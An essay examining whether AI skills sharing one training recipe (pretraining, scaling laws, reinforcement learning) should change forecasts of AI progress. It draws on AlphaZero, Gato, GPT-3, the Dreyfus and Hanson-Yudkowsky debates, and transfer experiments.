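AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It overtook Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), in under two hours. In eight hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go master Lee Sedol. This speed depended on 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained chess version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. People now supplied only each game's rules and a way of encoding the board and moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

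But Silver and colleagues also state that they trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, so the chess network could not play shogi. AlphaZero is good evidence that one learning method can suit several games with clear rules and a definite winner, but it provides no evidence that learning one of these games helps with another.

### One network, many teachers

Gato is an easier case to understand than the first widely capable language models, though it came later. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Gato, a single network, on 604 tasks. With one set of weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

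They made this possible by turning everything into tokens. They cut images into small squares and converted button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into whole numbers. Whatever the task, the network received one long sequence and was trained with the next-token loss. The loss counted only text and actions, not images or other observations, so that training improved only what the network would have to produce. Since many tasks look alike at the start, the network usually also received a recorded demonstration of the one it was supposed to do.

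Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and an expert program scores 100%. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. The network had only 1.2 billion weights because a larger one would have been too slow to control a robot in real time.

Gato had also learned from those expert programs. For the control tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own task, and trained Gato to imitate the recordings. The Atari specialists still outplayed Gato, as did a variant of Gato trained only on Atari, which beat human scores on 44 games. Gato therefore had the breadth of a general system, but its skills in games and robotics came from something closer to the bundle of separate programs. Adding another game would first have required an agent that could play it, or some other source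 of good examples.

### Tasks from a prompt

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had no such teachers. It had 1.5 billion weights and was a transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all language models now use. Radford and colleagues trained it on about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had upvoted. Then they tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do.

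The researchers chose the task by writing a beginning for the model to continue. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article. To get a translation, they wrote several pairs of English and French sentences, then one more English sentence and an equals sign. The network and its weights were the same for every task.

GPT-2's results were promising but mostly poor. On CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four reference systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 example questions. The best specialist system was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged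 that such scores were far from the best available but predicted that they would rise with more computing power and data.

Translation surprised Radford and colleagues most, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages. A later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on a standard measure of French-to-English translation. That was better than some systems built for the purpose, although the best comparable one scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 from English into French. Radford and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's strong grasp of English, which helps more when it is writing English. That looks like transfer from one skill to another, though they did not train a comparison model to test it.

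GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights and much the same method. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it with an instruction alone (*zero-shot*), with one worked example (*one-shot*), and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (*few-shot*). The examples were part of the text the model read, and its weights did not change. On CoQA, where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. On a trivia test, it beat systems trained specifically for that test.

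Arithmetic gave a clearer view of how one skill arose. Nobody set out to build an adding program, but the training produced a mediocre one. In the few-shot tests, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. The next largest model in the series, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit sums only half the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was calculating rather than recalling memorised sums.

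GPT-3 also had odd gaps in its skills. It could remove stray punctuation from inside a word about two-thirds of the time after seeing examples, but it could almost never read a word spelled backwards. This may be partly because the model receives text as tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as individual letters.

The name "few-shot learner" may overstate how much such a model learns from the examples in a prompt. Wei describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 examples with random answers, and its performance barely fell. The examples may have mainly shown the model what format to use. But when researchers swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" in the examples, larger models followed the swap, so they were using the examples' content.

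Later models have scored far higher than those of 2020, but the change in how people add a task has lasted. Adding a task took a week of training for Atari and a set of expert recordings for Gato, but a user of GPT-3 could try a new task by typing a few lines.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers paid for ever larger models partly because they could forecast the loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, found that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. Using ten times as much computing therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly 600,000 times as much computing, if the trend held that far.

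Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If α were 1/3, making the model eight times as large would halve the second term. A developer fits all five constants to the results of smaller training runs and then uses them to predict the loss of a larger one.

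The formula can also be used to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in computing into size. With ten times the computing, the model would be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow equally, each by a little over three times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on a wide range of tasks with the same computing budget. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens.

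The first scaling law correctly described loss as falling smoothly but was wrong about the best way to lower it. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the error partly to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for runs of every length, and partly to the team's reliance on very small models. The revised formula has lasted better. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses it with the same five constants, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that it also fits models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. The exponents were similar, although these models needed more data for their size.

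The loss is an average over all tokens, so a forecast of it can miss changes in individual skills. Suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model raises the probability it gives these answers from 0.1 to 0.9, it has learned to add, but its overall loss falls by only about 0.00002, which is too little to see on a graph. A much larger fall could come entirely from better guesses about style and punctuation.

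Wei suggests that when a model's loss falls from 4 to 3, its mathematics may improve a great deal even if its grammar was already perfect. On about 200 tasks, some scores rose steadily as models grew, some did not change, and others stayed near chance until the models reached a certain size and then climbed quickly. Two-digit addition in the GPT-3 series looks like the last kind. Wei expects further scaling to produce more abilities, but accepts that nobody can predict them just by extending the curves of smaller models. The most reliable trend in the field is in loss, which few people care about for its own sake. To predict performance in legal work or surgery from that trend, a forecaster needs separate evidence about how those skills vary with loss.

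### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text as its writers did, even the careless ones, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it for getting the answer right. RL is much older than language models, and on its own it had produced narrow systems. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao recalls OpenAI's early plan to turn games, and eventually the whole internet, into RL environments. OpenAI mastered the video game Dota and trained a robotic hand, but it never came close to a program that could use a computer or browse the web, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another.

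Yao divides RL into the algorithm, the environment, and the *priors*, meaning what the system has learned before RL starts. For decades, researchers concentrated on the algorithm and usually trained systems from scratch. Yao thinks they had the order of importance backwards. Language pretraining supplied the missing priors, and the algorithm turned out to be perhaps the most trivial part. Yao's recipe is language pretraining, scale in data and computing, and reasoning combined with acting.

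Yao came to value reasoning after using RL to train GPT-2 on text adventure games around 2019. The model took millions of steps to improve at one game, and the improvement did not carry over to new games. People do much better on a first attempt because they can think before they act. For example, they can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, so they should look in the locked chests. To let the model do the same, Yao treated a written thought as one more action it can take.

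In classical RL, this should make things worse. Yao imagines a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. Adding an unlimited number of empty boxes makes a blind choice worthless, and useless thoughts are like empty boxes. Yao's explanation is that a pretrained model doesn't choose blindly, because it has read a great deal of human reasoning and tends to produce thoughts that help. Yao admits to not fully understanding this. The essay is an insider's interpretation and includes no experiment that separates the contribution of each part.

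*How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment on one small problem, *parity*, which is to find the product of a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. With two numbers, this is the "exclusive or" problem that the perceptron could not learn. With 50, a neural network finds parity very hard to learn from questions and answers alone, because changing any single number reverses the answer.

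Multiplying a list of +1s and −1s becomes easy if the network can write out the intermediate steps. For the list +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the running products are +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, and the last of these is the answer. Each step needs only the previous result and one new number. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture in which a share p of the examples gave all the running products and the rest gave only the answer. They meant this to imitate the internet, where people post many bare answers and few full explanations.

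When p was 0.25, a model trained by prediction alone still did no better than guessing after more than ten million examples if it always chose its most probable next token. It was right only about half the time. But it had already learned the long method, because when it chose tokens at random according to its own probabilities, it wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those answers right.

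A short calculation explains the failure. The first number in a long answer is always the first number in the list, and a short answer happens to match it half the time. The first token therefore matches with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. Given a match, the probability that the answer is a long one is

p ÷ (1 + p)/2 = 2p/(1 + p).

The probability of continuing is greater than one half only if p is greater than 1/3. When p is 0.25, it is 0.4, so the most probable next step is to stop. The model writes the first number and stops, although it could have worked out the whole product. In the experiments, the transformers switched from failure to success when p was about 1/3.

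RL changes the mixture of long and short answers. In the simplest version, the model writes many answers, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. Long answers are nearly always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so the share of long answers among those kept is again 2p/(1 + p). This means the odds of a long answer double in every round. A share of 0.25 rises to 0.4 after one round, which is over the threshold. Crossing the threshold takes six rounds if one example in a hundred is long initially, and thirteen if one in ten thousand is. In the experiments with 50 numbers, accuracy rose from about 50% to 100% almost as soon as RL began, and the typical answer grew from one number to fifty.

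Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, pretraining followed by RL learns parity efficiently unless the long examples are exponentially rare. They saw the same pattern when small transformers learned to multiply five-digit numbers, where accuracy could rise from almost zero to 100%. They also further trained a pretrained Llama model on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which had worked solutions. More of this training improved its accuracy, but it levelled off below that of a model that had seen a worked solution for every problem, a gap that RL quickly closed.

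In the parity experiments, RL took a good method that was rare in the data and made it the usual one, but it discovered no new method. That fits Yao's claim about priors but also limits it, since RL can't make a method more common if the model has no chance of producing it. RL may have done more in the Llama experiment. After a rapid early rise, the model kept improving, and its solutions began to look different from those in the training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that it was drawing on its original pretraining, but they have not shown this.

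### More than one objective

"A single objective" accurately describes only pretraining. Post-training applies other objectives to the same weights. Training on chosen examples still uses the next-token loss, and Tsilivis and colleagues count it as part of the prediction stage. But RL and training on human preferences have different targets, and RL's target also depends on the task. Even the Llama experiment rewarded both a correct answer and the required format.

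RL changes the mathematics of training less than this list suggests. Tsilivis and colleagues describe RL for language models as guess-and-check, in which the model trains on its own guesses with the next-token loss, weighted by each guess's reward. But in RL someone has to decide what to reward, whereas in pretraining the next word of the document already provides the target, whatever the subject. A checker for school mathematics can't be used to grade contracts, so if RL on mathematics makes a model better at drafting contracts, the improvement has to come through transfer.

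## Why would a shared origin of skills bear on forecasts?

Many of a language model's skills come from one procedure, pretraining. This matters for forecasts only if it makes success in one field better evidence about success in another. A worked example with invented numbers shows when it does.

### Eight successes in a row

Suppose a training recipe is either far-reaching, with a 0.9 probability of succeeding in any new domain, or short-range, with a 0.3 probability. A forecaster who has seen no results thinks the two equally likely, and so gives the recipe a 0.6 probability of succeeding in a new domain.

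Developers then try the recipe in eight domains, and it works in all of them. The probability of this is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, if the recipe is far-reaching, and 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007, if it is short-range. The forecaster is now almost certain that the recipe is far-reaching, and puts the chance that it will work in a ninth domain at about 0.9.

| Successes so far, with no failures | Chance that the recipe is far-reaching | Chance of success in the next domain |
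|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.9998 | 0.90 |

Most of the change comes early, because each success triples the odds that the recipe is far-reaching. A failure would divide those odds by seven, so it would nearly cancel two successes.

Suppose eight separate projects each use a different method and have a known 0.6 chance of working. All eight working would be lucky, with a probability of 0.017. The ninth project would still have a 0.6 chance, because the forecaster already knew the success rate and learned nothing new from the results.

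That comparison makes the recipe argument look stronger than it is, because nobody knew the success rate of early AI projects in advance. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 thought every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After eight successes in eight separate projects, the chance of success for the ninth would be (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9, by Laplace's rule of succession. The forecaster reaches the same figure without any shared recipe. Separate projects can succeed or fail together for other reasons, such as researchers' talent, the price of computers, or a habit of picking problems that look solvable.

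So the third step of the recipe argument, that success from one process is better evidence than success from separate projects, needs a qualification. Past success in some fields is evidence about a new field whenever something links them. A common recipe is one such link, and probably a strong one.

The successes of today's models may also share a cause other than the recipe. *2024 letter* (2024), an essay by a researcher who worked on DeepMind's web-browsing agent, plays down the importance of algorithms and data. It argues that any sensible recipe will work if very strong researchers set themselves a clear test and keep working until the model passes it. If that is right, past successes are mostly evidence about researchers. Models would still have a good chance of succeeding in the next field, but only after somebody had done the work for it.

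### If the eight domains were easy

The chance rises from 0.6 to 0.9 because a short-range recipe would probably have failed in at least one of the eight domains. Suppose instead that all eight had plenty of text and answers that a computer could check, so that even a short-range recipe would succeed in each with probability 0.9. The results would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, so the forecaster would learn nothing about the recipe's reach, and the chance of success in a harder ninth domain would stay at 0.6.

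Mixed cases give estimates in between. If six of the eight domains were easy in this way and two were hard, the estimate would be 0.84, the same as after two successes alone. If a short-range recipe had a 0.8 probability of succeeding in each of the eight, the estimate would be 0.73. A long list of skills is therefore weak evidence by itself, and a forecaster needs to count the skills that a short-range recipe would probably have missed.

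Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, says a problem suits AI when it has a huge number of possible combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an efficient simulator. Go and protein structure fit this description. The *2024 letter* repeats it and also predicts that models will pass every test that people can state, but will fall short on every ability that people struggle to state. In its example from AI research, a developer can specify in detail how to run a study of scaling laws, but nobody can specify how Kaplan and colleagues came to think of looking for them.

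This prediction is hard to test, because someone can always say after a success that the ability turned out to be easy to state. To test it properly, a forecaster would have to sort fields into easy and hard before seeing the results.

How much the easy cases matter also depends on a person's initial estimate. For a sceptic who starts by giving a far-reaching recipe only a 1 in 100 chance, eight successes in hard domains would raise the estimate for the next domain to 0.89, almost the same as everyone else's. Two would raise it only to 0.35, compared with 0.84 for the forecaster who started with even odds. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology develops over history, and much less about technical facts. By this arithmetic, such a disagreement could survive a long record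 of success if most of the successes were in easy fields.

### Larger surprises in both directions

A shared recipe also changes how likely the extreme outcomes are. Suppose developers are about to try five new domains and have no results yet. With one recipe of unknown reach, or with five independent efforts that each have a 0.6 chance, the forecaster expects three successes on average. But the probabilities of particular outcomes are very different:

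| Outcome in five new domains | One shared recipe | Independent efforts |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Exactly three succeed | 0.103 | 0.346 |
| All succeed | 0.296 | 0.078 |

The shared recipe makes complete failure about eight times as likely and complete success nearly four times as likely. The average outcome is rather unlikely, because a far-reaching recipe usually does better than average and a short-range one usually does worse.

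Eight earlier successes in hard domains would cut the risk that all five fail to about 1 in 28,000, while eight in easy domains would leave it at 0.084, or about 1 in 12. A forecaster who mistakes easy domains for hard ones will therefore be overconfident about the average and badly underestimate the chance that progress stops in many fields at once.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the point about easy domains long before language models existed. Machine translation researchers had quickly built automatic dictionaries and felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field himself, called this an illusion in a report that Dreyfus later quoted, because the problems they had solved were "many but just the simplest ones" and the few that remained were very hard. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality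 Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) complained that many researchers were reluctant to give up the idea.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern of early success and later stagnation across the field. In chess, a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board in 1956. Nine years later, the main improvement was that machines could play on a full-sized board, though badly. A ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. In geometry, the developer of a theorem-proving program wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. In translation, five government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years and mainly learned how complicated language is.

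Some researchers defined progress as any movement towards the final goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The mistake he described is called the first-step fallacy. It is hard to tell whether a field's method will never reach the goal, like climbing the tree, or will get there with enough effort, like following a long road.

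Dreyfus tried to answer that by looking at how the programs worked. In a recorded chess problem, a player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Programs could only count out, so they did well at games like checkers, where this was feasible, and badly at chess, where the possibilities multiply too fast. Dreyfus traced the trouble in translation, problem solving and pattern recognition to the same source, the assumption that all thinking consists of small, explicit steps.

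Dreyfus also argued from a shared origin, but he predicted failure. Researchers had written the programs separately, as the recipe argument emphasises, yet the programs all rested on a common assumption. If that assumption was wrong, all four areas were likely to stall at the same time, and Dreyfus thought they had. The contrast between separate early systems and one modern recipe is therefore less sharp than it looks.

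Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote the fullest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). According to Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Papert showed that Dreyfus had misdescribed several programs and had judged whole research projects by their earliest results. Papert compared this to judging "workers in aerodynamics by their ability to fly". He also distinguished a "Turing barrier", which is a mathematical limit on what any computer can do, from a "theory barrier", which is a limit on what researchers currently know and moves as they learn more. Papert accused Dreyfus of declaring things impossible merely because he could not think how to do them.

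History supports Papert's view of what computers could do. Stager and Martinez point out that computers have since beaten the world chess champion, become useful translators and surpassed people at many kinds of pattern recognition. But a theory barrier can take decades to cross, and Papert's distinction gives no way to estimate how long. Dreyfus could therefore be wrong about the limits of computers but right that the programs of 1965 were poor evidence of rapid progress.

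Chess counts against Dreyfus's argument because more of the same general approach eventually worked. Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by counting out possible moves on an enormous scale. Translation needed a different approach, in which systems learned from large amounts of text. The two fields looked equally stuck in 1965, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this difference from the record of successes and failures alone.

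### Performance and competence

People constantly infer one skill from another. In an example from Brooks's 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, a traveller who gets clear directions from a stranger reasonably asks the same stranger how to pay on the bus. Brooks argues that people go wrong when they apply this habit to machines. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer any questions. Its *performance* on the task was good, but it lacked the general *competence* people would expect from a person who performed as well.

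Inferring one skill from another works with people because their skills have a shared origin. A stranger who knows the streets has probably lived in the city and taken the bus. Brooks thought the machine learning of 2017 gave no reason to make this inference, because each new problem needed its own training data, data-processing code and custom learning structure. That premise is out of date, since a single model can now caption a photograph of people playing Frisbee and also discuss Frisbees. The *2024 letter* notes that people already take this mixing of text, images and sound for granted.

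Brooks can reasonably reply, though, that a model acquires skills very differently from a person growing up in a city, so skills that go together in a person may not go together in a model. Econlib, an economics website, describes a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI does very well on one task and confidently fails on another that looks almost identical. A legal assistant may come to trust a system that handles 95% of contract reviews very well, and then be misled when it gets a routine clause wrong. In Gans's model, scaling improves average performance but doesn't remove such failures. A shared origin can justify inferring one skill from another, but a forecaster has to test AI models to find out which skills go together, since experience with people is a poor guide.

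### The bitter lesson

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Brooks all warn against generalising from success. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that one pattern from seven decades of AI research does generalise: general methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject, by a large margin.

Sutton gives four main cases. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with the addition of learning through self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that needed much more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later took the trend further. In computer vision, modern networks have replaced nearly all of the programs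 researchers once wrote to look for edges and particular shapes.

According to Sutton, researchers usually begin by building their knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which relies on search and learning. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Computing power hardly changes over a typical project, so adding knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more power becomes available, and search and learning can best use it. Sutton also considers the world too complicated for anyone to write down, and so advises researchers to build in only the methods by which a system can discover things for itself.

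Cheaper computation helps every field in which search or learning works, so progress in these fields has a common cause that is still operating. The recipe argument therefore offers a reason to expect the next success, which a list of skills does not. But Sutton's cases support only the claim about a shared method, since each field still had its own systems. "The Bitter Lesson" is also little help in predicting when successes will come, since the one in Go came two decades after the one in chess.

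All four cases are also fields where success is fairly easy to measure, because a game has a winner and a transcript or an image label is right or wrong. A sceptic could therefore count most of them as easy. Sutton could answer that speech and vision did not look easy to the people who spent careers on hand-built methods for them, and that general methods have since succeeded at much of ordinary language, where right and wrong are far less clear.

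Econlib reassessed the essay in February 2026 and concluded that Sutton was right about the direction, citing AlphaZero, language models and computer vision. But it argued that scaling alone isn't enough. Human insight still matters, though people now use it to steer the training of large systems, for example by rating their answers, instead of writing intelligence directly into the program. A reader, Brent Buckner, objected that Sutton recommends better general learning methods, so the need for them doesn't count against his lesson. That seems right, but it doesn't cover ratings from specialists in one field, because a developer may need new ones for every field.

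### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Much of it was about whether intelligence consists of many separate tools or a few general methods.

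AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* summarises Hanson's view that intelligence depends mainly on having many tools that are not fully general. He thinks the more specific tools provide most of the value, as with other kinds of tools. In his view, academic subjects can often be reduced to a few principles, but organisms and industries improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to do the same. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten major insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and that humans outcompete other animals because of a better underlying design. If Hanson is right, success in eight fields mainly means that somebody has built the tools for each of them, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it could mean that somebody has found one of the few methods that matter.

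AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, gave Yudkowsky and Hanson a test case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed that it used no human games or hand-made features, had a simpler design than earlier versions, and became superhuman after three days of playing itself. Centuries of human Go knowledge proved unnecessary. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to believe that the need for such accumulated knowledge, and for specialised parts from many companies, would keep AI from advancing quickly across many fields. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that the program was clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if even a truly general system had to progress slowly and separately in each field, a system without that generality should not have advanced so fast.

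Hanson was mostly unpersuaded. He replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that give superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He had claimed that such tools would not be enough, because most real problems need complicated combinations of them, but never that researchers had found them all. He also noted that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

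Language models then fitted neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's view perfectly. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented that he thought much of Yudkowsky's essay also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power beat more specialised systems. Yudkowsky has since said that Hanson did not think something like GPT-3 should exist. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in some 700 pages of debate, is less favourable to Yudkowsky. It agrees that simple networks now do a lot across many fields, but reports finding no clear passage in which he predicted this. It does credit him with dismissing Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Hanson had considered promising. It also credits Hanson with expecting computing power to matter greatly and AI designs to converge on a standard, so that an improvement to one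 system would help others.

The review finds no clear winner on the value of human knowledge, but leans towards Hanson if language models matter more for general intelligence than Go programs do. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, and developers choose the mixture carefully. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the same network can absorb law, chemistry and cookery without a special part for each. Hanson's is that the knowledge still had to exist first, so the recipe's easy successes may end where the written record becomes thin. Both can be true, in which case a shared design would be good evidence for forecasts about fields that people have written a lot about, and much weaker evidence for forecasts about the rest.

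### Does origin add anything to breadth and past trends?

A forecaster may already know how many things AI systems can do and how quickly that number has grown. If a shared recipe makes new skills easier to add, the growth rate should already reflect that. On this view, the shared origin explains the trend, but knowing about it doesn't improve the forecast.

Computer chips offer some evidence that a trend can continue after its original cause stops. Until the 2000s, processors became faster largely because their clock speeds rose. When clock speeds stopped rising, engineers turned to chips with several cores, and computing power kept growing. A forecaster who extended the trend in computing power would have done better than one who knew about clock speeds and expected progress to end when they stopped rising. The *2024 letter* uses this comparison to answer the complaint that scale used to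 give models new abilities in bundles, while developers now had to unlock each one separately.

But trends also stop, and knowing their cause can help a forecaster predict when. Brooks used to show research sponsors how much music storage an iPod offered for about $400. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Extending the trend to 2017 gives about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection. A forecaster couldn't have predicted this from the five data points alone, but might have guessed it by asking why people were buying more storage.

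Expecting a trend to level off can be just as wrong. Fisher and Severini describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to early internet use and expected use to level off at around 72% of the population. In the United States, internet use is now about 92% and still rising. Hanson's remark about centuries was also an extrapolation from past trends, averaged over all fields. Within three years of that remark, GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few typed lines.

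Suppose the two companies described earlier, one with a bundle of separate programs and the other with a single trained model, have been adding skills at the same rate. The company with the single model still has the better chance of early success in a new field. But if the supply of useful text runs out, it may stall in every field at once, while the other company carries on wherever it can find specialists. A shared origin of skills can therefore worsen the outlook as well as improve it.

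Several observations would show how much weight it deserves:

- Developers could test a model in a field before doing any work on that field. Frequent success would favour a far-reaching recipe, especially where text is scarce and answers are hard to check.
- They could record whether each new skill takes less labour and data than the last, which was not so for the General Problem Solver.
- Researchers could test for transfer, with an identical model that lacked the extra training as a comparison.
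- They could follow many fields through successive models. Gains and stalls that arrive together suggest a common cause, though it might be a larger budget and not the recipe.

A forecasting contest would be the most direct test of whether knowing the origin of skills improves forecasts. One group would see only what past models could do and when. A second group would also learn how developers had trained those models, including which skills had received special work. Both groups would then predict the next model's results in fields the organisers had chosen beforehand, and the chance that it would fail in most of them. If the second group did no better on either prediction, knowing the origin of skills would add little to what a good forecaster already knows.

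## Does training on one skill improve others?

Experiments on transfer, which train a model on one task and test it on another, give very different results depending on how similar the tasks are. The second task may be the same puzzle with new rules, another job done on a computer, or a question from another field. Transfer between fields matters most for forecasts.

### The same task under new rules

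In a card game called General Points, the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a Llama model with 11 billion weights on a version in which the jack, queen and king count as 10. They trained one copy by *imitation*, which means copying example answers with the next-token loss, and another by reinforcement learning (RL), after some imitation to teach it the answer format. They then tested the model with the jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13. Under these new rules, RL raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%.

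The gap between RL and imitation was much larger in a street navigation task. The models practised giving compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. RL raised the share of correct steps on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation cut it to 1.3%.

A score of 1.3% is suspiciously low, since guessing would do better. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied such collapses in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. For Sokoban, they trained models by imitation to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. Success fell almost to zero. When they kept the new instruction but changed the scoring program to accept only the old words, success returned to about its normal level. The models could still solve the puzzle, but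 they had learned to ignore the instructions, which had never varied during training.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by giving each training example its own random words for the four moves. The models could then handle commands they had never seen. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also helped the models with harder puzzles, such as those with a larger grid, a second box or a fifth card. With both changes, imitation matched or beat RL. RL still contributed, though, because the worked reasoning came from a model that the team had first trained on each task with RL.

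All of this is transfer between very similar tasks. A model that can still play when a king is worth 13 has learned the game, not just one set of instructions, but it hasn't shown any ability outside the game.

### Combining old skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They invented 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no model could have read about them. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, which turns "aab" into "ab". Another puts each letter in brackets. Applying the first and then the second to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the brackets keep the two a's apart.

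Yuan and colleagues first taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights all 25 functions by imitation. They then used RL to train it on problems that used one function or two in a row, and tested it on functions they had left out of the RL stage. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never practised chains that long. Accuracy on chains of three stayed close to zero when RL used only single functions, and never rose above 2.6% when the model instead imitated its own correct solutions to two-function problems.

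Then they tried a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned only the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After RL on chains of string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it solved 35%. RL on single string functions raised the figure only to about 20%, so most of the gain came from practice at combining steps. But a model with the same training on chains and no Countdown basics failed completely.

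This is some of the clearest evidence that a general skill can transfer between tasks, because the experimenters controlled what the model had learned about both tasks. They also chose tasks with clearly separate parts. It's harder to say what basic skills go into drafting a contract, or whether a model has them.

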